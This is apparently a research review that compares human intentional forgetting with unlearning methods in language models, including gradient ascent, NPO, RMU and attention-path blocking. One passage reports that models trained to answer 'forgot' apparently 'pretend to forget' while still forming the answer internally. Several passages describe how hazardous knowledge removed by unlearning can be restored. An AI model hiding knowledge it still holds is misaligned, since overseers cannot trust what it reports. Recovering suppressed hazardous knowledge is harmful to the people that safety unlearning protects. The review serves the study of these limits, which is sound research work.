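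They also concluded that the whole list had become accessible again, but their evidence is indirect because they didn't ask students to recall it. The four words that students had just seen again might have caused as much interference as sixteen older ones, in which case the other twelve could have stayed inaccessible.

Basden, Basden and Wright (2003), in *Part-list reexposure and release of retrieval inhibition*, disagreed with both conclusions. They found less directed forgetting when people had seen at least half of the forgotten words again, but no change when people had seen only a quarter. Seeing the words again helped even in tasks that did not refer to the original list. Only the words that people had seen again seemed to return. If so, recovery after re-exposure is poor evidence that the words were still stored, since people may have relearned them.

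Testing words that people have *not* seen again avoids this problem. Bäuml and Samenieh (2012), in *Influences of Part-List Cuing on Different Forms of Episodic Forgetting*, had 72 students study lists of fifteen unrelated nouns. At the test, half of the students saw ten words from the list and tried to recall the other five from their first letters. The rest saw only the first letters of those five. The table gives the percentage of the five words that the students recalled.

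| Instruction after the list | First letters only | With ten words from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | 42.8 | 25.6 |
| Forget | 21.1 | 30.6 |

Seeing ten words from a list they had been told to forget helped students recall the other five. When they had been told to remember the list, seeing ten of its words made recall of the rest worse. The ten words were unrelated to the other five, so students could hardly have worked out the answers from them, and some of the missing words must still have been in memory. The improvement was only just significant, but Goernert and Larson had found the same pattern in 1994 with eight words as cues. Four cues had not been enough in an earlier study by Goernert, which fits Basden and colleagues' finding that people need to see a good part of the list.

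Recovery was incomplete, however. The 30.6% is still well below the 42.8% that students recalled from a list they were told to remember when no extra words distracted them. The remaining words might have been lost, or ten cues might have been too few to retrieve them.

Bäuml and Samenieh found a similar benefit when students had forgotten a list after an imagination task, but not when earlier lists had interfered with it. They suggest that the ten words take people back to the mental setting in which they studied the list. The same may happen when people forget over time. In *Selective restudy can reset recall of forgotten information*, people who restudied some items also recalled the others about as well as they had right after first studying them, though they then began to forget those items again. They could not have relearned the other items from the restudy, because it did not include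 them.

Re-exposure seems to be less effective at restoring memories in think/no-think experiments. In *The impact of retrieval suppression on conceptual implicit memory*, Taubenfeld, Anderson and Levy (2018) asked 40 students to suppress 22 words ten times each. The students then saw every word again in a task about categories, but still recalled fewer suppressed words than baseline words afterwards. The researchers took this as a sign that suppression affects memory for the words themselves, not for the setting in which people learned them. But the task did not ask students to think back to the word pairs, and according to Bjork and Bjork, this kind of re-exposure would not restore a forgotten list either.

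### Influence without recall

Information that people cannot recall may still affect what they do. Bjork and Bjork asked students to fill in the missing letters in words. The students completed 74% of the words from a list they had been told to forget, 81% of those from a list they had been told to remember, and only about a quarter of those they had not studied. The difference between 74% and 81% was not significant after allowing for how often students solved the new words. The much larger difference between studied and new words is strong evidence that the forgotten words had left some trace in memory. It does not show that students still knew which list the words came from, because the puzzle only required them to think of the word.

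Bjork and Bjork ended their 1996 article by speculating that forgotten information might sometimes influence people more than remembered information. They based this on work by Larry Jacoby and colleagues, who had asked people to read aloud a list of nonfamous names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. A day later, the names seemed familiar but people could no longer tell why, and they called 16% of them famous, compared with 8% of new names.

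Bjork and Bjork (2003), in *Intentional Forgetting Can Increase, Not Decrease, Residual Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information*, combined this task with the list method. Forty-eight students studied 24 names of people who were not famous. The experimenter told half of them to forget the list because it was the wrong one, and told the others to keep remembering it. All of them then studied 24 slightly famous names. Later, they saw old and new names and judged whether each was famous. The experimenter reminded them that nobody on the first list was famous, so anyone who remembered seeing a name there could answer no.

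The forget group wrongly called 52% of the first-list names famous, compared with 36% in the remember group. For new names that were not famous, the figures were 21% and 19%. A second experiment with another 48 students gave almost the same pattern, with 46% in the forget group and 27% in the remember group. The students called names from the forgotten list famous more than twice as often as new names, so those names must have left a trace. The same names served as old ones for some students and new ones for others, so the difference can't be due to some names sounding more famous.

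The names could have been equally familiar to both groups, with the remember group better at recalling where a name came from and correcting the mistake. The difference between the groups therefore does not show that the trace was stronger in the forget group. The second experiment supports this reading. After each judgement, students said whether they had seen the name earlier that day. The remember group correctly identified 57% of the first-list names as both old and not famous, compared with 36% for the forget group. The forget group more often seemed to place a name on the famous list, and more often did not remember seeing it at all.

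Overall, the forget group recognised 65% of the first-list names and the remember group 77%. This conflicts with the usual finding that the list method leaves recognition intact, and Bjork and Bjork called it somewhat surprising. The experiment therefore cannot show that the names were still in memory at full strength, but it does show how incomplete forgetting can be worse than none. Bjork and Bjork suggest that a juror who tries to forget inadmissible evidence may be less able to guard against its influence, though they did not test jurors.

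In a related experiment, reported in *Influences of Intentional and Unintentional Forgetting on False Memories*, Kimball and Bjork (2002) used lists of words that shared a theme but left out the theme word itself. A list might include *bed*, *dream* and *night*, but not *sleep*. People told to forget a list recalled fewer of its words but were more likely to falsely recall the theme word. Their memory of the theme had evidently survived, even though they had trouble recalling the words that produced it.

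#### Indirect tests after suppression

Suppression may weaken even this kind of influence. People usually answer questions about a word faster if they have recently studied it. In earlier work, patients with amnesia showed the same advantage as healthy people, which suggests that it does not depend on consciously remembering the word. Taubenfeld and colleagues had students answer category questions, such as "Is cider a kind of beverage?", as fast as they could. The students answered faster about studied words than about new ones, but not about words they had suppressed.

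The statistical evidence for that apparent erasure is unclear. If suppression had removed the advantage, students should have been slower on suppressed words than on words they had studied and then left alone. Across all words, that difference was not significant, though it came closer to significance (p = 0.071) when the analysis included only words that students had definitely learned. More importantly, the same students then recalled 81% of the suppressed words when they saw the original cues, compared with 86% of the baseline words. A word can therefore show no measurable influence on one indirect test and still be easy to recall a few minutes later.

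Taubenfeld and colleagues describe other studies with similar results. In three experiments, Kim and Yi found that having seen a drawing before helped people less in identifying it again if they had suppressed it. In a study by Hu and colleagues, people stole a ring in a mock crime and then suppressed their memories of the theft. A timed sorting test that normally reveals guilty knowledge then failed to detect theirs. But Angello, Storm and Smith found that suppression had no effect on indirect tests of how words look, even though direct versions of the same tests did show forgetting.

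The contrast with the list method may be real. If an instruction to forget a list blocks access to the occasion on which the list was learned, it should not affect performance on a puzzle that does not refer to that occasion. If suppression acts on the memory of an item, it could also reduce the item's influence on other tasks. But the two groups of studies also used different tests, so either the method of forgetting or the type of test could explain the difference.

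### Time and the original setting

A memory that returns without further study must have been stored all along. If an instruction to forget only blocks retrieval, the block might wear off, but there is little evidence that time alone removes it. Bjork and Bjork found no return of interference after an arithmetic task. In Abel and Bäuml's 2017 experiments, the forget group recalled less after twenty minutes or a day than it had at first. They also describe a 2005 study by Joslyn and Oakes, who had people keep a diary for two weeks. After the first week, some of them were asked to forget the events they had recorded so far. A week later, they recalled fewer of those events than people who had been asked to remember them. Forgetting under the item method also lasts for one or two weeks in some of the studies that Nickl and Bäuml review.

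To show recovery, an experiment has to find that people recall more than they did before, or more than similar people tested earlier. A shrinking difference between groups is not enough, because it can shrink when only the remember group gets worse, as happened after the imagination task. The experiment should also use different words or different people for the two tests, since recalling a word on the first test makes it easier to recall on the second.

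In a 2012 study of retrieval-induced forgetting, Storm and colleagues tested 64 students on half of the words after five minutes and on the other half after a week. They found that the forgetting could last the whole week, whereas several earlier studies had found that it was gone within a day. MacLeod and Macrae, who carried out one of those earlier studies, had argued that inhibition ought to be temporary, because permanent inhibition would amount to erasing the memory. But a lasting block would still differ from erasure if another cue or a little retraining could bring the word back.

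Abel and Bäuml's forget group recalled more of the first list after twenty minutes of a boring task than after twenty minutes of demanding tests, which is the clearest hint that forgotten words can return without help. The students' thoughts may have drifted back to that list during the boring task, but even then they could only have gone over words they still had in memory.

Restoring the original setting is a more direct test, because it gives people no information about the missing words. Sahakyan and Kelley found that people forgot less after returning to their earlier frame of mind, which is good evidence that some of the words were still stored. Abel and Bäuml also cite a 2011 study by Lehman and Malmberg in which people learned lists of words grouped by category. When the experimenters gave them the category names at the test, directed forgetting disappeared. Category names make guessing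 easier, but they should help the remember group too, so guessing alone probably doesn't explain the result.

Posthypnotic amnesia is a dramatic test of whether forgotten material is still stored. The hypnotist tells people to forget only after they have finished learning, so poor learning can't explain the forgetting. The signal that lifts the suggestion contains none of the missing material, so it can't reteach what people then recall. Geiselman and Bagheri describe a 1983 study in which the same people were tested under hypnosis and in an experiment where they were told to forget words while awake. Those who forgot most under hypnosis also recalled the fewest of these words. This suggests that the two kinds of forgetting share a mechanism, although some people may just be more willing to follow any instruction.

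### Whether anyone has shown storage loss

None of these experiments shows that people lost a memory completely because they were told to forget it or kept it out of mind. The theory of disuse rules out complete loss because one of its premises is that storage strength, once gained, is permanent. The experiments did not establish that premise. Other theories allow for complete loss, which becomes more plausible as a memory fails more tests.

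Even complete failure on a sensitive test can be misleading. In the earlier work on the category task, some patients with extensive damage to memory areas of the brain did no better than chance at recognising words they had seen five minutes before. They still answered questions about those words faster than questions about new ones, and this speed advantage was as large as in healthy people. A researcher using only the recognition test might have concluded that no memory of the words was left.

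Brain imaging provides the best case that suppression changes the stored memory itself. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe work by Gagnepain and colleagues in which people suppressed memories of photographed objects. Activity fell in the hippocampus, as in other suppression studies, and also in visual areas used to perceive objects. Afterwards, having seen the objects before helped people less when they had to identify them. In a later study, suppressing unpleasant scenes also affected the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. If suppression reaches the areas that hold a memory's content, it could weaken that content as well as block access to it.

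But the scans recorded activity while people were suppressing the memory. Low activity in an area can mean that the memory there has weakened or that the person has temporarily stopped retrieving it. The later loss on the identification task is better evidence of a lasting change, but it was only a reduction, so some trace of the objects may have remained. It could also reflect inhibition that had not yet worn off.

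A stronger test would use Ebbinghaus's relearning method. After suppression, people would relearn the old word pairs alongside new pairs of equal difficulty, and experimenters would count the repetitions each kind needed. If people relearned the suppressed pairs faster, some memory of them must have survived. If both kinds took equally long, and restoring the original setting didn't help either, storage loss would become a serious possibility. Even then, an experiment with few participants could miss a small difference, and any loss would affect only the pairings, not the words themselves.

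## How unlearning methods change a language model

Researchers who have kept a copy of a language model from before unlearning can return one part of the model to its earlier state and see whether the forgotten information comes back, which psychologists can't do with a person's memory. They can also read the model's internal activity layer by layer. This evidence is more direct than a recall test, though it has its own weaknesses. The results depend on which of several quite different unlearning methods the developers used.

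A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose "Trieste" is a single token, and the model gives it a probability *p* of 0.9 when a user asks where our minor novelist was born. The loss on this answer is −log *p*, or about 0.11. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss.

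### Making an answer less likely

Gradient ascent does the opposite. The developer adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

L = log *p*, averaged over the forget set.

Training lowered the model's loss on the material to be forgotten, so raising that loss should roughly undo the training. As *p*, the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, falls from 0.9 to 0.09 and then to 0.009, the loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 2.4 and then to 4.7. The loss has no upper limit, so the method has no natural stopping point.

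Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that models trained by gradient ascent alone soon lose their general abilities and write gibberish. They traced the problem to the size of each step. In a simple classifier, each step lowers the score of the unwanted answer by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that answer. The steps therefore grow as the answer becomes less likely, and are largest once the model has stopped giving it.

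Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), minimises

L = (2/β) log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β), averaged over the forget set,

where *p*₀ is the probability before unlearning and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. They adapted the formula from a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, and kept only the worse ones. Unlike the gradient-ascent objective, this one cannot fall below zero. NPO also multiplies each gradient-ascent step by the weight 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β), where *r* is *p*/*p*₀. The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes unlikely. The table shows the push on the score for "Trieste" when β is 1.

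| Probability of "Trieste" | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

NPO behaves more like gradient ascent as β gets smaller. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does. On TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors, they got reasonable results when forgetting half the data, while earlier methods did poorly with a tenth. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set is called gradient difference.

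A later comparison was less favourable to NPO. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested statistically whether unlearned models differed from one that had never seen the forget set. A p-value near zero means the test could easily tell the two models apart. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the average p-value for NPO was 0.81 when the model had to forget 1% of the authors, 0.24 at 5% and 0.00 at 10%.

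### Where the probability goes

Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, lowering one must raise others. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that much of the probability removed from the target moves to answers that were already likely, which are often rephrasings of the target. They call this the squeezing effect.

Suppose the model gives "She was born in Trieste" a probability of 0.6, "Her birthplace is Trieste" 0.2, "Trieste, in Italy" 0.1 and all other answers together 0.1. Unlearning then lowers the first sentence, which is in the forget set, to 0.03. If the remaining answers keep their relative proportions, the second sentence rises to about 0.49 and the third to about 0.24. The model now rarely produces the first sentence, but the chance that it names Trieste has only fallen from 0.9 to about 0.76. In a real network, the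 scores of related sentences also change together, so the remaining answers may not keep exactly the same proportions.

Li and colleagues give an example from TOFU, in which a one-billion-parameter Llama model had learned that the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO reduced the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06 and a standard measure of word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20. But when asked which language she writes in, the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English." Gradient ascent did even better, with zero on both measures, but the resulting model only repeated the word "always" when asked about the professions of another author's parents.

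To see whether the rephrasing was typical, they sampled many answers from the original model and grouped them by probability. Another language model then rated how similar in meaning the sampled answers were to those in the forget set. The most probable group was the most similar. The NPO model's answers were rated only slightly less similar than that group, and well above those of a model retrained without the data. During unlearning, gradient ascent and NPO both at first raised the probability of the most likely alternatives. Gradient ascent later made these unlikely too, while under NPO they stayed likely.

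In the squeezing effect, the answer that replaces the original contains the same fact, so the effect is not interference in the psychologists' sense. It is closer to forgetting the exact words of a sentence while remembering the gist.

### Scrambling the internal activity

Another family of methods changes the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer before the model chooses a token. In representation misdirection, the developer picks a layer and trains the model so that its hidden states at that layer move towards a chosen target when it processes text from the forget set.

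*Representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, uses a random target. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets it out, the developer draws a random direction **u** once, fixes a size *c*, and minimises

‖*h*(forget text) − *c***u**‖² + α‖*h*(retain text) − *h*₀(retain text)‖²,

where *h* is the hidden state of the model in training, *h*₀ is that of the original, and α sets how much the retain set counts. When a user asks about the novelist, the hidden state that would have led to "Trieste" ends up near the same meaningless point as the hidden states for everything else in the forget set. The later layers have little to work with. A variant called adaptive RMU scales the target to the size of the original hidden state, which makes the method effective in later layers too.

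*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced this family along with multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Its first version compared the model's hidden states for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject, and pushed the model towards the novice state rather than in a random direction. Training changed only three layers. In a seven-billion-parameter model called Zephyr, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers, were trained to find the right answers in the hidden states and did only slightly better than chance at every layer.

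A random target seems to work by masking the useful signal. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with Zephyr in *Beyond forgetting*. Adding a large random vector to the hidden states reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 54.4% to 25.6%, while removing the component of the hidden states along a random direction reduced it only to 50.2%. Removing a random direction takes away little because that direction is unlikely to line up with anything the model uses, but enough noise along any direction can mask the useful signal.

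They also tried target directions that carry a meaning. When they pushed hidden states towards a direction associated with truthful answers, the model lost about as much hazardous knowledge, and its score on a truthfulness test rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. When they used a direction from negative to positive sentiment, the model recognised only 43.9% of negative texts as negative, down from 82.5%. These tasks were unrelated to the forget set, so the choice of target can change how a model behaves well outside the material it was meant to forget.

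### Teaching another answer

A developer can also train the model to give a substitute answer, such as "I don't know" or another plausible city, which somebody has to make up. The objective is the ordinary −log *p*, where *p* is now the probability of the substitute instead of the true answer. Unlike gradient ascent and NPO, this method specifies which answer should become more likely.

Models trained only on refusals tend to refuse too much. In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) address this in two stages. To make a model forget Stephen King, they first train it on refusals to questions about him. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones. On questions about King, the model earns part of the reward for refusing and part for mentioning King's name. On matching questions about someone else, such as J. K. Rowling, it earns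 the reward for not refusing and for staying close to the original model's answer.

This training teaches the model which questions to answer and which to refuse, so the model must still recognise when a question is about Stephen King. The reward does not require the model to lose the facts about him.

### Telling a model to forget

A request in the prompt is the closest match to the instructions in directed-forgetting experiments. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, tried this with Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They counted a model as forgetting only if it answered "forgot". A plain instruction never produced this answer, and the models also got none of the other questions right, so the instruction may have confused them. Newer models follow instructions far better, and might well follow this one.

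Takashiro and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to respond to a pair of special markers. If the markers enclose "Paris" and the user asks where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should output "forgot". If they enclose "Japan", it should still answer "Paris". The words marked in the test had not been marked in training, so the models couldn't rely on memorising which ones to avoid. On questions about real authors, the smaller Llama model output "forgot" for 85% of the questions where it should have, and answered 80% of the others correctly. On general knowledge questions, the figures were 92.3% and 42.7%.

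Takashiro and colleagues used the logit lens to see what happened inside the models. This technique applies a model's final step to the hidden state at an intermediate layer, which shows the token the model would produce if it stopped there. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" appeared inside the model as it processed the marker that ends the user's turn. At the last token of that marker, where the answer was due, "forgot" became the top prediction only in the final layer. Takashiro and colleagues concluded that the models "pretend to forget".

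Their measurements across many questions support this less firmly than the example does. They scored how consistently the correct answer was the top token across the layers, with 1 apparently meaning every layer. Models changed throughout the network scored 0.14 to 0.42 on general knowledge but only 0.02 to 0.06 on the real authors. When they trained only the last layer, the scores were almost all zero. Yet the earlier layers of those models were unchanged, so training can't have erased anything there. The logit lens can evidently miss an answer that a model can produce.

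The task also makes the main finding less surprising. A model has to compute that the answer is the marked word before it can correctly output "forgot", so we should expect "Paris" to form somewhere inside it. The result is good evidence about this kind of instruction, but it doesn't show that models trained by gradient ascent or RMU also form the answer internally.

### Where in the network the change happens

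Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. The other part, a feed-forward network or MLP, is where researchers think much of a model's factual knowledge lies. Its output is a weighted sum,

*m*₁**v**₁ + *m*₂**v**₂ + … + *m*ₙ**v**ₙ.

The value vectors **v** are weights that don't change with the input, and each makes certain tokens more likely. The coefficients *m* depend on the input and determine how much each value vector contributes. Unlearning could therefore change the value vectors, or leave them intact and change the coefficients.

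Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested these possibilities on two seven-billion-parameter models, LLaMA 2 and OLMo. They chose ten well-known concepts for each model and unlearned them with two methods. One was gradient difference and the other was direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. They then restored one component at a time from the original model, in blocks of five neighbouring layers, and asked ten questions about each concept. Their recovery score was

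1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring),

where the error is the average squared difference between the model's token scores and the original model's. A score of 1 means full recovery.

| Component restored | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, any layers | below 0.001 |
| Attention, middle and late layers | above 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
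| Attention and coefficients together | above 0.9 at the peak |

Restoring the value vectors did almost nothing, but restoring the coefficients brought back most of the original output, even though the value vectors were still as unlearning had left them. Hong and colleagues concluded that these methods change how the model retrieves knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. They also found that as four unlearning methods increasingly changed a model's answers about the target, its answers to unrelated questions changed too.

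The score of zero for the value vectors is stronger evidence than the high scores for the coefficients. The restored coefficients came from the original model as it processed the question, so, like the cues in a recognition test, they may have carried part of the answer.

In *TULIP*, Kim and colleagues tested how much information a transplant of this kind can supply. They trained one Llama model on all the TOFU authors and another on everything except the forget set. The second model alone predicted 61% of the tokens in the forget-set answers, presumably because many can be guessed from grammar and context. When the researchers replaced a single hidden state in this model with the corresponding one from the first, it predicted every token correctly, although it had never seen the facts. By some intermediate layer, then, the answer has already formed, and the remaining layers only convert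 it into output.

The donor model had not been through unlearning, so this does not show what unlearning leaves behind. But it suggests why changing the last layers would look like forgetting without being very deep, since the answer could still form in earlier layers and fail only in the readout. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that this is true of existing methods in general. Kim and colleagues also found that the layer where the answer is complete varies widely between inputs. A method like RMU that works on one fixed layer may therefore act on some facts before they form and on others afterwards.

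Other work suggests that unlearning also depends on changes before the last layers. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports that training only the last two layers unlearns poorly, even though the training signal is strongest there. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' result, because the coefficients in the last layers depend on the output of earlier layers. Restoring attention also helped restore those coefficients.

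*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) compared different parts of the network as places to unlearn. The most effective was the first set of MLP weights, which produces the coefficients that scale the value vectors in the second set. Changing the second set did much more harm to general performance and was less important for forgetting. The paper suggests this is because only changes to the first set can switch a unit off completely, after which further training cannot update the weights on either side of it. If so, a change in access to stored knowledge may be hard to reverse.

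#### Cutting the path to an answer

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing*, set out to block retrieval. Some parts of a model's attention mostly look at nearby tokens, while others look far back. Chen and colleagues identify points in a text where the model seems about to turn to something new, along with earlier sensitive tokens that it keeps consulting. They then train the model to pay less attention to those tokens from those points. The objective is

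α × (average attention on the chosen paths) + (1 − α) × (loss on the retain set + change in local attention),

with α set to 0.3. The formula contains no penalty on the answer itself.

In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 58.6% to 27.7%, and accuracy on general knowledge fell from 68.2% to 62.8%. Restoring the original model's contributions along the chosen paths raised accuracy on the hazardous questions to 47.2%, while restoring them along the same number of random paths raised it only to 28.8%. The chosen paths recovered about 63% of the lost accuracy, as we would expect if the rest of the network could still use the knowledge. However, as in Hong and colleagues' experiment, the transplanted activity came from a model that still had the knowledge.

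#### A network small enough to trace

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) used a tiny network in which, unlike in a language model, they could follow each piece of information. The network compresses sixteen numbers to four and tries to reconstruct all sixteen. Each input number stands for a feature that may be present or absent. Because the features have to share space, they could place two of them, A and B, in opposite directions along the same line. They then trained the network to stop reporting B.

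The detection score is how often the network gave a higher B output to an input with B than to one without it, so chance is 0.5. When training could change only the output stage, detection fell to 0.505. Restoring a single number in that stage, the bias for B, raised it to 0.815. Training had left B's signal in place but pushed it below the threshold for any output.

The researchers also revived the B output by taking the absolute value of the signal, which removed the threshold. But the output rose most when A was present and B was not, and detection fell to 0.159, far worse than chance. Controls matter because a model can start talking about a forgotten subject again without having recovered the right information.

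The result changed when the compression stage was also trained. Restoring the bias then had no effect (0.501), and a linear probe found almost no trace of B in the four compressed numbers (0.511). A more flexible probe still detected B, though less accurately than before suppression (0.722, down from 0.931), and it too fell to chance when a little noise was added.

Training the network only on its other fifteen outputs shrank B's contribution to about a hundredth of its former size, as long as B still appeared in the inputs. B had begun to interfere with the other features, and training reduced that interference. When the researchers set B to zero in the inputs, its contribution did not shrink. Practice on retained material can therefore weaken a suppressed memory, at least in this network.

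Samanta and colleagues note that the restored bias came from a saved copy of the network, and that the first result partly follows from the design, since freezing the compression stage guarantees that its contents survive. They also say the study does not establish that unlearning in language models works this way.

### Blocked, outcompeted or damaged

Refusal training and in-prompt forgetting look most like adding a competing response. The model learns to answer certain questions with "I don't know" or "forgot", and it has to recognise the subject to do so. For in-prompt forgetting, the logit lens shows both responses in the same model, with the new one stronger by the final layer.

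Chen and colleagues' attention method is the clearest case of blocked retrieval, because it trains the model to block paths to the knowledge, and reopening those paths restores much of it. Gradient difference also blocks retrieval, if Hong and colleagues are right. NPO probably does too, because it is closely related to gradient ascent, though their restoration experiments did not include it. NPO's block can be very narrow, covering one wording of a fact but not others. The categories overlap. Direct preference optimization trains a competing answer, yet in Hong and colleagues' experiments it left the value vectors as usable as gradient difference did. A new response and a blocked path may be two descriptions of the same change in the weights.

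RMU and similar methods damage the representation, at least while the model is processing material like the forget set. Unrestrained gradient ascent damages much more, as in the case of the model that could only say "always". Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, see a general pattern in which methods either leave knowledge recoverable or ruin the model's other abilities.

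A model's representation of a subject can be damaged without the stored information being lost. *The WMDP Benchmark* argues that the method does more than hide information, because probes failed to recover it. This is better evidence of loss than any available for gradient difference. But those probes were linear, and in the toy network a linear probe failed where a more flexible one succeeded. The method also changed only three layers, so whatever the other layers had stored about the subject was still there, even if the model could no longer use it.

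## Does the comparison between people and models hold?

People and language models can both fail to produce information that they still hold in some form. If the failures are of the same kind, psychologists' tests should help researchers examine unlearned models. The argument runs as follows:

1. When people forget on purpose, they mostly lose access to memories that they still have.
2. Developers train and judge unlearning by a model's outputs, much as psychologists judge forgetting by what people recall.
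3. Systems that fail in similar ways on the outside may share the same kind of failure inside.
4. Tests that expose blocked retrieval in people should therefore expose it in models.

An argument by analogy can make its conclusion plausible, but only experiments on models can confirm it. Each step also faces a serious objection.

### How researchers have used the comparison

Some papers mainly borrow terms from research on human forgetting. *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (2024) states that machine unlearning parallels motivated forgetting. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) calls forgetting "short-term" if a model quickly recovers a concept and "long-term" if recovery takes extensive fine-tuning. Psychologists use these terms for how long people retain information, so the paper borrows little of the theory behind them.

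*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* makes fuller use of the psychology. It objects to the usual standard, a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data, because nobody can check this from the released model alone. Its alternative is a guessing game. Someone draws a text either from the retain set or from a mixture of the retain and forget sets, with equal probability. An observer sees only the model's output and guesses the source. For every set *D* of possible outputs, the paper requires

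|log [Pr(mixture given output in *D*) / Pr(retain set given output in *D*)]| ≤ ε.

If ε is 0.1, seeing the output can raise the observer's confidence from 50% to at most about 52.5%. The paper calls this "blurring" and cites think/no-think and directed forgetting as support. But suppression lowers recall of no-think words below that of baseline words, which makes the two sets easier to tell apart. The human results fit better if the comparison is with words people never learned, but the paper proposes replacing that kind of standard. The paper's mathematical guarantees do not depend on the psychological findings.

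*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) derives a prediction from ACT-R, a theory in which recall depends on activation spreading between linked concepts. If unlearning only suppresses output, the links should remain, and prompts that activate densely connected knowledge should still be the most likely to make the model reveal what it was meant to forget.

In his 2007 essay *Inhibition as an Essential and Contentious Concept in Memory*, Bjork gives a reason to be cautious about comparing people with machines. He repeats his 1989 remark that inhibition, unlearning and spontaneous recovery are "not easily compatible with the computer metaphor", which leads people to think in terms of storing, scanning and erasing. The objection applies to conventional computers, where a file is either there or deleted. Bjork expected artificial neural networks to make psychologists more willing to consider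 inhibition, and language models are networks of this kind.

### Small effects in people

The claim that people mostly block retrieval rests on small and disputed effects. The list method gives the best evidence. Suppression-induced forgetting is slight, and a registered online replication did not find it. Item-method forgetting may mostly reflect poor learning. People in these experiments also still recall much of what they tried to forget, whereas unlearning can reduce a model's accuracy to chance, and more drastic forgetting in people might work differently.

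Research on ordinary forgetting gives the claim some support. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) argue that there is no decisive evidence that people ever permanently lose stored information. They describe a study by Berens and colleagues in which people learned where words belonged. Over time, people recalled fewer locations, but they recalled those as precisely as before. If the memories had faded gradually, they should have become less precise. However, this evidence comes from memories that people could still retrieve, and the others may have been lost.

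*Learn to Forget* (2020) draws the opposite comparison from biology, basing an unlearning method on "active forgetting", which it describes as a process in the brain that eliminates all traces of a memory. Tempel, Niederée and colleagues, who support the inhibition account, propose in *Temporarily Unavailable* that inhibition weakens the memory itself rather than blocking access to an intact one, so that no cue works well until the inhibition wears off. They concede that a change of mental context could explain most of the findings attributed to inhibition.

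### Who does the forgetting

A person who tries to forget has to use her own mental control and can't choose which connections in her brain to alter. With a model, the developer is the one who wants the fact forgotten, and he works from outside and can alter any weight, including those that store the fact. People may therefore be limited to blocking a memory, a limit that developers may not share. Developers also don't always train on outputs alone, since RMU directly changes a model's internal activity.

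Models may also lack the control people have over old information. An instruction to forget an earlier list can free people from its interference. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models with prompts that updated the values of many keys, each 125 or 350 times, and then asked for the final values. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of keys doubled, though it fell more slowly for larger models. But ignoring old information in a prompt, as these models had to do, is different from losing information stored in weights.

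Inhibition may not require a wish or an executive, however. Bjork endorses a definition from 1883, in which one structure stops another from working, while the other keeps its power to work and resumes once the restraint lifts. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, found something similar after unlearning facts about celebrities. They scored each neuron, a single number in the model's internal activity, by

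activity × change in the answer's probability per unit of activity.

A neuron's score is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it opposes it. For most unlearning methods, the negative scores grew by more than the positive ones fell. Erasing the facts should have shrunk the positive scores, so Yang and colleagues concluded that unlearning had mainly added inhibitors and left the neurons that carry the knowledge in place.

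This is the best evidence for an inhibition-like mechanism, but it does not rule out interference. A neuron that promotes the wrong answer, "Vienna", also lowers the probability of the right one, "Trieste", so it gets a negative score just as a neuron that directly suppresses "Trieste" would.

### Storage and retrieval in the same weights

A language model uses its weights both to store facts and to find them. If storage and retrieval can't be cleanly separated, "blocked retrieval" may not describe a distinct kind of failure in a model.

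Gershman and colleagues suggest where a line might lie. In a key-value memory, keys help to find information and values hold its content, much as a book's index directs readers to its text. They propose that the hippocampus stores keys and the neocortex stores values. They also cite a theorem about linear layers, the simplest building blocks of a network. After training by gradient descent, the output of such a layer for an input **x** is

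**xW**₀ + (**x**·**x**₁)**e**₁ + (**x**·**x**₂)**e**₂ + …,

where **W**₀ is the initial set of weights, **x**₁ and **x**₂ are inputs from training, and **e**₁ and **e**₂ are the corrections that the layer learned from them. Every training input has its own term, so Gershman and colleagues say that these layers never forget, although access may be lost.

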